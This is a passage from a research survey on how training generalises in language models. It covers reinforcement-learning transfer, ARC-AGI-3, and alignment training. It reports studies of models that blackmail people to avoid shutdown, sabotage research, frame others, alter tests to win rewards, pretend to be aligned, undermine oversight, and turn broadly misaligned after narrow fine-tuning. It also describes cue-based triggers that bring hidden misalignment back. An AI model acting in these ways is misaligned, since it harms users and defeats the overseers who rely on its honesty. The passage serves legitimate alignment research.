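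However, the hardest problems in that comparison were the ones the first model had trained on. On a separate balanced test, the same kinds of model solved 52.5% and 50.0% of the hardest problems, and the untrained model also solved 50.0%. The advantage of training on hard problems was clearer for the smaller model, which solved 47.5% after training on hard problems, 32.5% after training on easy ones and 22.5% before training. For this model, training on easy problems also helped with hard ones. The team picked the best version of each model using this same test, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

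For the second stress test, the team collected about 45,000 problems and used a language model to measure how similar their meanings were. They trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested on five groups at increasing distances from it.

| Change in accuracy after RL (points) | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-billion-weight model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
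| 7-billion-weight model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Each group had only 80 problems, so a change of 2.5 points is two problems, and the losses on the problems least related to training could be chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence. Gains also faded in *The Generalization Spectrum*, although RL still helped slightly with unrelated problems there.

The last test changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new one in the problem. In one example, the model had to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. To evaluate $\frac{3x-2}{x-2}$ at $x = 0$, it should have first computed $0 - 2 = -2$ in the numerator and then multiplied by 3. The result under the new rule is $\frac{-6}{-2} = 3$, but the model followed the usual order and answered 1.

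Accuracy on such problems was 41.2% for the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. The mistake is like counting a king as 10 after the prompt has changed its value to 13. But the models had already seen the usual rule throughout pre-training, and Chen and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on these problems before RL, so the result can't show that RL made them less able to follow a new rule.

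### One example can be enough

Narrow RL can teach skills that extend beyond the training task. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RL on one repeated mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning about as much as RL on thousands of problems. The model also improved in other subjects, and its test scores kept rising after it had mastered the training problem. Its responses included self-reflection more often.

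One problem can't contain the methods needed for all the others. The researchers conclude that the base model already had the ability and that RL brought it out. This fits the mathematics of RL, which makes some of a model's existing answers more likely. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its steps or completes its calculations, a reward on one problem can strengthen those habits, which also help on many other problems.

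Very narrow practice produced a broad gain here, which counts against a simple version of the student comparison. But RL of this kind is limited, because a reward can bring out checking and careful calculation only if pre-training has already taught them. Training on one example has much less to bring out in a field where the base model knows little. That may partly explain why training on mathematics helps with code, which is plentiful in pre-training data, but helps less with subjects that depend on specialised knowledge.

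#### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Some of the gains may reflect the particular models and tests more than RL. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. On a standard test, random rewards still produced most of the improvement that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models generally didn't benefit from random rewards. The researchers suggest that RL strengthened habits Qwen had acquired in pre-training, such as reasoning in computer code.

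*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) offered another explanation, which is that a Qwen model had probably seen the same test in pre-training. When given the first part of a question, the model could often supply the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, correct rewards improved the model but random ones did not.

A model may have both useful habits and memorised problems, and either one would make a small amount of RL look more powerful than it is. The contrast between Qwen and Llama in Stojanovski and colleagues' MATH results also raises suspicion of contamination but doesn't prove it, since the models differ in many other ways.

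Chen and colleagues argue that leaked data don't explain their results, because RL raised scores above the model's scores before RL. This doesn't rule out leakage, because RL may make it easier for a model to use answers it has already memorised, just as later training can hide knowledge that a model still has. Their similar results with Llama are better evidence, but they show only that the gap between training on the two sets is small and don't explain why.

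### Unfamiliar games and undisclosed training

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the grid puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and aim of each game by trying things. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, but the best frontier model at release scored 0.50%.

Models of that period were already very good at mathematics and programming contests, so the low score supports Sutskever's view that such skills carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks. But in September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for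 managing what the model keeps in its context.

The March score is no longer evidence that frontier models can't handle such games, but the cause of the rise is less clear. Astra may be better at learning new tasks in general. OpenAI may also have trained it on similar games, since the format had been public for months and a developer can generate imitations without seeing the test games. In that case, the result would resemble an agent's success on new Procgen levels. Both explanations predict a large rise, so the score isn't evidence for one over the other, and both may be partly true.

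A list of Astra's training environments would help separate the two explanations. Hu and colleagues could sort their tests into familiar and unfamiliar subjects because they chose only models whose developers had disclosed the RL data. Even then, they could not remove the effects of pre-training. For most leading commercial models, outsiders know neither the pre-training text nor the RL tasks.

One way around this is to give every model some practice before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the concern that a higher score may only reflect more exposure to the type of task. If brief training removes one model's lead over another, familiarity probably explained much of that lead. Earlier versions of this method used SFT, which requires suitable training data. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's training data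 mostly concern reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. The paper therefore uses RL at test time, which needs no separate training set.

This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show whether a high score will carry over to ordinary work. Finding that out would require testing a model on a kind of task that appeared only after its training ended. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a test for the models of March 2026, but it no longer was one for GPT-6 Astra, released almost six months later.

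## Alignment training: when narrow data stays narrow and when it spreads

Developers also train models to behave well, for example to be honest and to refuse to help with crimes. No training set can cover every situation where a model might do harm, so this alignment training is useful only if it carries over to situations the developers didn't anticipate. Experiments on whether training carries over in this way have given opposite results. Training a model on ten thousand examples of resisting temptation hardly improved its behaviour in very similar situations, while training models on a few thousand examples of insecure code led them to praise Nazis.

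### Ten thousand refused temptations

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to correct this. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three such tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

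The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Fine-tuning the model on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

The team then generated new answers with instructions added to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant declined the temptation in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

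The third data set looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave.

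| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | – | 22 |
| Temptations like the test, declined | 30 | 15 |
| The same kind, with ethical reasons | about 29 | about 3 |
| The same kind, with ethical reasons, larger set | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice, without revising the users' questions | – | 2 |
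| Advice, without revising the final answers | – | 19 |

Training on advice worked as well as training on test-like scenarios that had 28 times as many tokens. Almost all of the advice's benefit depended on the final revision, and the rate was 19% without it.

The test scenarios closely resembled the training ones, so the 15% result is not a failure of far transfer. The model had learned little even about scenarios like these. One likely reason is that the team had selected answers the model already tended to give. SFT on such answers changes a model little, just as Sheikh's base model learned almost no new mathematics from its own correct solutions.

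Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because revising an answer also makes it less like what the model would have written by itself. A fairer comparison would use revised answers that differed just as much from the model's own writing but gave no ethical reasons.

### Good results on the test and bad behaviour elsewhere

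The two kinds of successful training differed on a broader automated assessment of many types of misbehaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall, ahead of those trained on the small and large sets of test-like scenarios. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

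Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn against training on a test of this kind. If blackmail is one symptom of a wider problem, training the model not to blackmail removes the evidence but leaves most of the problem. They still think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one known trick.

They traced the original failures mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, but in the dilemmas the model could send emails and act on its own. They think the model fell back on patterns from pre-training, including stories about dangerous AI, where safety training gave little guidance. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

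To narrow the gap, the team changed some of their RL tasks by adding descriptions of tools the model never needed and making the introductory instructions more varied. They left the user's harmful request unchanged. Mixing in these tasks made the model improve faster on the temptation tests. The team calls the effect substantial in their introduction, and small but significant in their detailed results. Because they made both changes together, the tool descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

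The team also wrote texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them designed around the blackmail test. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later RL.

Anthropic built the models, wrote the training data and designed the tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to its models and data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work differently elsewhere and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

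### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered the opposite effect, which they named emergent misalignment (a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer contained a security weakness that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

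Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control experiments. One model trained on the same requests with secure code. Another trained on the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code was not enough by itself. The effect depended on the assistant giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

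*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual way to score the answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

Rates on this measure vary widely. Turner and colleagues (2025) reached 40% in a model with 14 billion weights trained on harmful advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured only 4.5% in a model with 32 billion weights trained on bad medical advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that these rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. Across 8 models and 13 data sets, they found that models with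 similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI created 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. In one example, a model trained on bad car advice recommended that a user who needed money rob a bank.

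RL could produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in a single subject, and it became misaligned more broadly. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so the broad change can't come only from copying details of misaligned text. Some models became incoherent as RL continued, so the team measured earlier versions instead.

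Forgetting safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues used SFT on wrong answers to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same SFT. But forgetting may contribute in some cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most upvoted answers also caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

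### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Adding enough harmless data seems to prevent misalignment, but the amount needed differed between code and health advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure. For health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless data can hide the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, which resembles the format of the coding data. The rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained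 on only 20% insecure code.

A second experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient and harmless recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same message about a road trip. The model misbehaved in ways other than poisoning fish, but only in settings related to fish or the sea.

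Dubiński and colleagues also reexamined the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on these data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt. The control worked better for GPT-4o, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with that prompt.

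As with Anthropic's temptation tests, a good score on the standard questions did not show that the problem was gone. The same is true after corrective training. GPT-4o, trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, was almost never misaligned on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was still low, at about 0.4%, but this was about ten times the rate without it.

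### Cheating learned through RL

The wrong answers in these experiments were deliberate, but RL can teach bad behaviour that nobody intended. If a program checks a model's code with a few tests, the model may learn to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became broadly misaligned. They first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned. Safety training based on conversations improved its behaviour but left it misaligned in some other contexts.

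Misalignment spread less in other experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. It did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the training still changed its behaviour outside coding.

A 2026 experiment used RL alone, without documents that described cheating. The researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable checks. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more on some tasks outside the training set. But they showed almost no broader misalignment, even on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. GPT-OSS-120b did not become misaligned even when the researchers told it during training that cheating was strictly forbidden, so that it would have to disobey to earn rewards.

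Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after SFT on insecure code. The lack of documents may explain why the result differed from Anthropic's, since they could teach a model to associate many separate tricks with one bad character. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the models, the tasks and probably the amount of training.

How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 ways to exploit a faulty check, then tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat in new ways, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to do so unprompted.

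### A local habit or a change of character

Wang and colleagues propose that narrow training causes broad changes by strengthening a persona, one of the many kinds of people a model learns to imitate in pre-training, such as a criminal or a sarcastic adviser. Strengthening such a persona makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on training data that contains bad advice. But the persona also includes opinions about money, power and people, and these appear in answers on other subjects.

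To look for such personas, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, each associated with a direction. One feature responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

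This suggests one explanation for both the narrow and the broad results, which is that training finds the smallest change to the model that fits the data. That change can be a habit tied to the training situation or a change in the model's character. The idea is similar to simplicity bias, except that what counts as a small change depends on the large amount a model has already learned before fine-tuning.

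#### A small model of the choice

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this could work. Let the log-odds of a harmful answer be

$$s = -6 + b + ck,$$

where $k$ measures how strongly a prompt resembles the training prompts. The number $b$ changes behaviour everywhere, like a change of character, and $c$ changes it only where $k$ is above zero, like a local habit. Before training, $b = c = 0$, and harmful answers have a probability of about 0.25%.

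Suppose that $k = 1$ for coding prompts and 0 for unrelated ones, and that training on insecure code raises $s$ to 6 on coding prompts, which makes a harmful answer 99.75% likely. This requires $b + c = 12$. Gradient descent moves both numbers equally, so it arrives at $b = c = 6$. On unrelated prompts, $s$ is then 0 and half of the answers are harmful. Measured by $b^2 + c^2$, this change has size 72, whereas a change that affects only coding prompts, $b = 0$ and $c = 12$, has size 144.

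Harmful behaviour spreads less when the training situation is more distinctive. With $k = 3$ for coding prompts, gradient descent arrives at $b = 1.2$ and $c = 3.6$, and only 0.8% of answers to unrelated prompts are harmful. This solution is nearly local, though its value of $b^2 + c^2$ is still slightly lower than that of the purely local solution (14.4 compared with 16).

Adding harmless conversations about other subjects gives the model examples with $k = 0$, which keep $b$ near zero. If $k = 1$ for coding prompts again, $c$ has to rise to 12. Only 0.25% of the model's answers to the standard questions are then harmful, but the rate is 50% for a question with $k = 0.5$, perhaps because it asks for a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern, though with lower rates.

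#### Which solution is easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly in real models. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. This is the most direct support for the account.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other questions. No schedule led to a clearly narrower solution, and the differences on the largest sets of questions were at most about 4 points out of 100.

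This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. In the two-number model, changing the learning rate can't alter the balance between $b$ and $c$, because every example moves them in the same proportion. Making the learning narrower in that model requires different data or a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. The experiment also covered only one AI model and one data set.

#### Distance from the training prompts

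Li and colleagues dispute the idea that a misaligned model has taken on a new character. They ran the training and test prompts through the model before fine-tuning and measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation for prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more harmful on prompts closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set.

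For comparison, the team prompted unmodified models to be evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.08 for these models and −0.75 for fine-tuned models tested on the same questions. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't simply switch on an evil character, because then the two kinds of model should have behaved alike.

The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and odd artistic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. In the two-number model, this corresponds to changing how much the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

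These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a persona that grows stronger in some contexts than in others. The correlations overstate how well distance predicts individual answers, because the team averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with a single misaligned persona. They took a model trained on bad medical advice, found the direction in which its activations had shifted, and removed it. The misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from this model the direction found in a copy of the starting model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. The two data sets had therefore changed the starting model in different ways.

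#### Why the request makes a difference

The idea that training makes the smallest change that fits the data also explains why training on identical code had different effects in Betley and colleagues' experiments. A helpful assistant is already fairly likely to supply insecure code when a user asks for it to teach a class, so training has little to change. It is very unlikely to give the same answer to a user who wants working code, so training has to change the model more.

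Some developers use this idea in a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant, and they leave it out afterwards. This reduces misalignment on the standard questions. Kutasov and colleagues describe doing the reverse, placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers. This made the good behaviour less expected, and training then reduced misbehaviour by more.

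However, some prompts can still trigger misaligned behaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious. When later told to be direct and honest, it gave misaligned answers, but the original model did not when given the same instruction.

The researchers also tested whether training on familiar answers reduces this misalignment. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers and another on a Qwen model's, both with an instruction that made false answers expected. When the test included the same instruction, the misalignment rate was 11.6% for the first copy and 21.6% for the second. In a similar experiment, training on its own answers helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one.

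### What the account does not predict

The idea that training makes the easiest available change explains many results after the fact, but it would be more useful if it could predict from a data set how far the effects of training will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a score, calculated from the model's activations before fine-tuning, that was meant to rank data sets by how much broad misalignment they would cause. The score failed to do this, because the two most harmful sets scored no higher than the educational code, which was meant to be the harmless comparison. Distance may still help predict which questions a particular fine-tuned model will answer badly.

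How much the answers require a model to change isn't a reliable guide either. Obviously wrong advice should require a larger change than subtly wrong advice, because a helpful assistant should be less likely to give it. Yet Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent.

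Dubiński and colleagues found that on some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined as the share increased. Training more copies of the model did not remove the pattern. In the two-number model, by contrast, adding insecure code can't lower the misalignment rate on a question that resembles the code.

The account also needs a separate explanation for each model family. A change that is easy to train into GPT-OSS may be hard to train into Qwen, which would fit EleutherAI's results. But nobody measured this difficulty before training, so calling the observed change the easiest one only restates the result.

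Small details of the data, such as the length of answers, can also matter. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. This suggested that one broad change could quickly reverse another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery in another set of experiments, but much of it depended on a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers made the answers similar in length without changing their meaning, they could again switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

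## Choosing training data for transfer

Nobody can yet reliably predict from a data set how far the effects of training on it will spread, but developers can choose data that make narrow rules less useful, partly through how many different tasks they include. Researchers have studied the effect of the number of tasks in a setting simple enough that they could calculate what an ideal specialist and an ideal generalist would each answer.

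### How many tasks a model needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on small regression problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A prompt gave up to 16 inputs $x$ with their outputs, $y = w^\top x$ plus random noise, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt without changing its weights. The inputs and noise were new in every prompt, but the tasks came from a fixed set.

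A specialist assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{specialist}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w_i^\top x_j\big)^2.$$

Here $S_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A generalist uses ridge regression, which works from the examples alone, apart from a slight pull towards zero:

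$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the best possible method if the tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, as they did here.

The difference is easy to calculate when each task is a single slope. Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has slope 5. The prompt gives two examples, both with $x = 1$ and $y = 5$. Slope 1 misses each by 4, so its total squared error is 32. Slope 3 misses each by 2, for a total of 8. The weights are $e^{-64}$ and $e^{-16}$, so slope 3 gets practically all the weight and the specialist estimates a slope of 3. Ridge regression estimates $10/2.25$, or about 4.4. With ten such examples, it would estimate 4.9, while the specialist would still estimate 3.

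The specialist is more accurate than ridge regression on the tasks it was trained on. If the two examples came from slope 3 and both had $y = 3$, the specialist would predict 3, and ridge regression would predict about 2.7. The specialist therefore has the lowest possible training loss, and one might expect enough training to turn every model into a specialist.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the specialist and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. To find where this change became permanent, the team increased the number of prompts per task. Additional prompts made the models more like the specialist below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, even though this gave them a higher training loss than the specialist's. More examples of the same tasks can therefore reduce transfer when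 there are too few tasks.

#### Where the threshold lies

The threshold roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of values in a task, a modest increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers raised it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model, where the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell with 100.

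Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and found two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the model memorised the chains and identified which one had produced the prompt. With more, it learned to count how often each state followed another in the prompt, which works for any chain. But memorisation eventually took over unless there were more than about 7,000 chains, a figure the team extrapolated from how long the switch took. According to Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before this switch. A developer with a moderate number of tasks may therefore get a general model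 by stopping training early.

Gibson and colleagues also showed that the lower threshold depends on which method the model learns first. The threshold doubled when they made the model learn the general method more slowly, and rose tenfold when they identified the chain for the model. A fixed template or label for each task might have a similar effect in ordinary training data, because it also makes the task easy to identify.

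Training on many tasks isn't enough for transfer if the tasks are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave transformers an unlimited supply of regression tasks from only part of the possible range. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training directions all lay within a certain angle of a central one. When this angle was below about 120°, the models did worse on directions outside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all directions. When the outputs were noisy, the change came at about 135°.

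An angle of 120° is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because in ten dimensions it includes about 94% of all directions. The models could fill in a small gap in the range almost perfectly, but not a large one.

A developer can't use these numbers to work out how many tasks a language model needs. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks. Their results are more useful as a warning that the same additional data can help or harm transfer, depending on the number of tasks and how much they differ.

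### More tasks or more examples of each

In larger settings, the important comparison is between different ways of dividing the same amount of data. *CUA-Gym* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that operate a computer. One model learned from 300 recorded runs in each of 10 environments and another from about 38 in each of 80, so both had about 3,000 runs. The model trained on more environments did modestly better on a separate test of computer use. Doubling the number of runs across all 80 environments also helped, so the amount of data still mattered.

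Spreading a fixed amount of data over more tasks leaves less data for each. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts. For a learner with fixed features, more tasks improved accuracy on new tasks but reduced it on the training tasks. A learner that could develop its own features also improved on new tasks, and it lost much less accuracy on the training tasks.

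Adding training environments helps less as the collection grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% without the training environments to 38.5% with 1,978 of them, and the biggest gains came before the collection reached 500. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on up to 200 environments with images, using the same amount of computation each time. Adding environments sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it.

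A developer who can't collect many new tasks may be able to combine existing ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) builds larger problems out of several simple ones, so that each task appears in different positions and next to different neighbours. The average test scores of a model with 4 billion weights were:

| RL training | 50 environments | 300 environments |
|---|---:|---:|
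| None | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Each environment used separately | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Environments combined | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Combining 50 environments worked slightly better than using 300 separately, by 0.4 points. Combined problems are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference. The gain from combining all 300 is better evidence that the method helps.

Which tasks a developer adds also matters. Xu and colleagues wrote a second generator to cover situations that random programs rarely produced. It first chose a situation and then built a program that led to it. This is practical if someone can list the steps a task requires, as with a small programming language, but nobody has a complete list for legal advice or medicine.

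### Varying the wording and the answers

In the earlier card-game experiments, more varied instructions made SFT models much better at adapting to new ones. Rewording is easy, and it is most useful for varying features that should not affect the answer, such as names, the order of the facts or the level of formality. But it can accidentally change the problem. "Ann ate 2 apples and has 3 left" and "Ann has 3 apples and eats 2" use nearly the same words but have different answers, so someone has to check the new versions. If one language model writes all of them, they may share a style that becomes a new cue.

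The form of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. Nishat and colleagues compared models that wrote out the finished grid for each ARC-style puzzle with models that wrote a short program to produce it. Writing programs raised accuracy from 33.7% to 59.0% for the mixture-of-experts model and from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Adding written descriptions and reasoning to the prompts raised T5Gemma's accuracy from 0% to 15.6% when the model wrote grids, but lowered its accuracy when it wrote programs. Added explanation can therefore reduce accuracy on the target task, so a small-scale test is worth running first.

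When problems are limited, it helps to train on several different answers to each one. In Sheikh's experiment, repeating the same solutions damaged a model's reasoning, but using a different correct solution each time a problem came up avoided that damage. Hou and colleagues found that many different answers could bring SFT up to RL's level of transfer. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model succeeds. Collecting 12 correct answers takes about 24 attempts if half of them succeed, but 240 if only 5% do. Without a limit on the number of answers kept per problem, the easiest problems will fill most of the training set.

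Training a model on its own answers is less useful for changing what it does. For example, Anthropic's transcripts of a model refusing temptations had little effect until they included ethical reasons for refusing. If the model rarely shows a behaviour, the developer needs to get answers from another source, or to prompt the model for better answers and remove the prompt before training.

### Removing near-duplicates

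Near-duplicates change how often each pattern appears. In the earlier model with two features, a shortcut that fails in a share $q$ of the examples soon contributes about $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$ to the score. If 900 of 1,000 problems agree with the shortcut, that contribution is 2.2. Adding nine light rewordings of each of those 900, but none of the 100 exceptions, expands the data set to 9,100 problems and raises the contribution to 4.5, although the rewordings add nothing new. Removing them restores the original balance.

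A developer can remove near-duplicates and then choose how many epochs to train on what remains. Each epoch uses every example once, so adding epochs doesn't change the proportions of the data.

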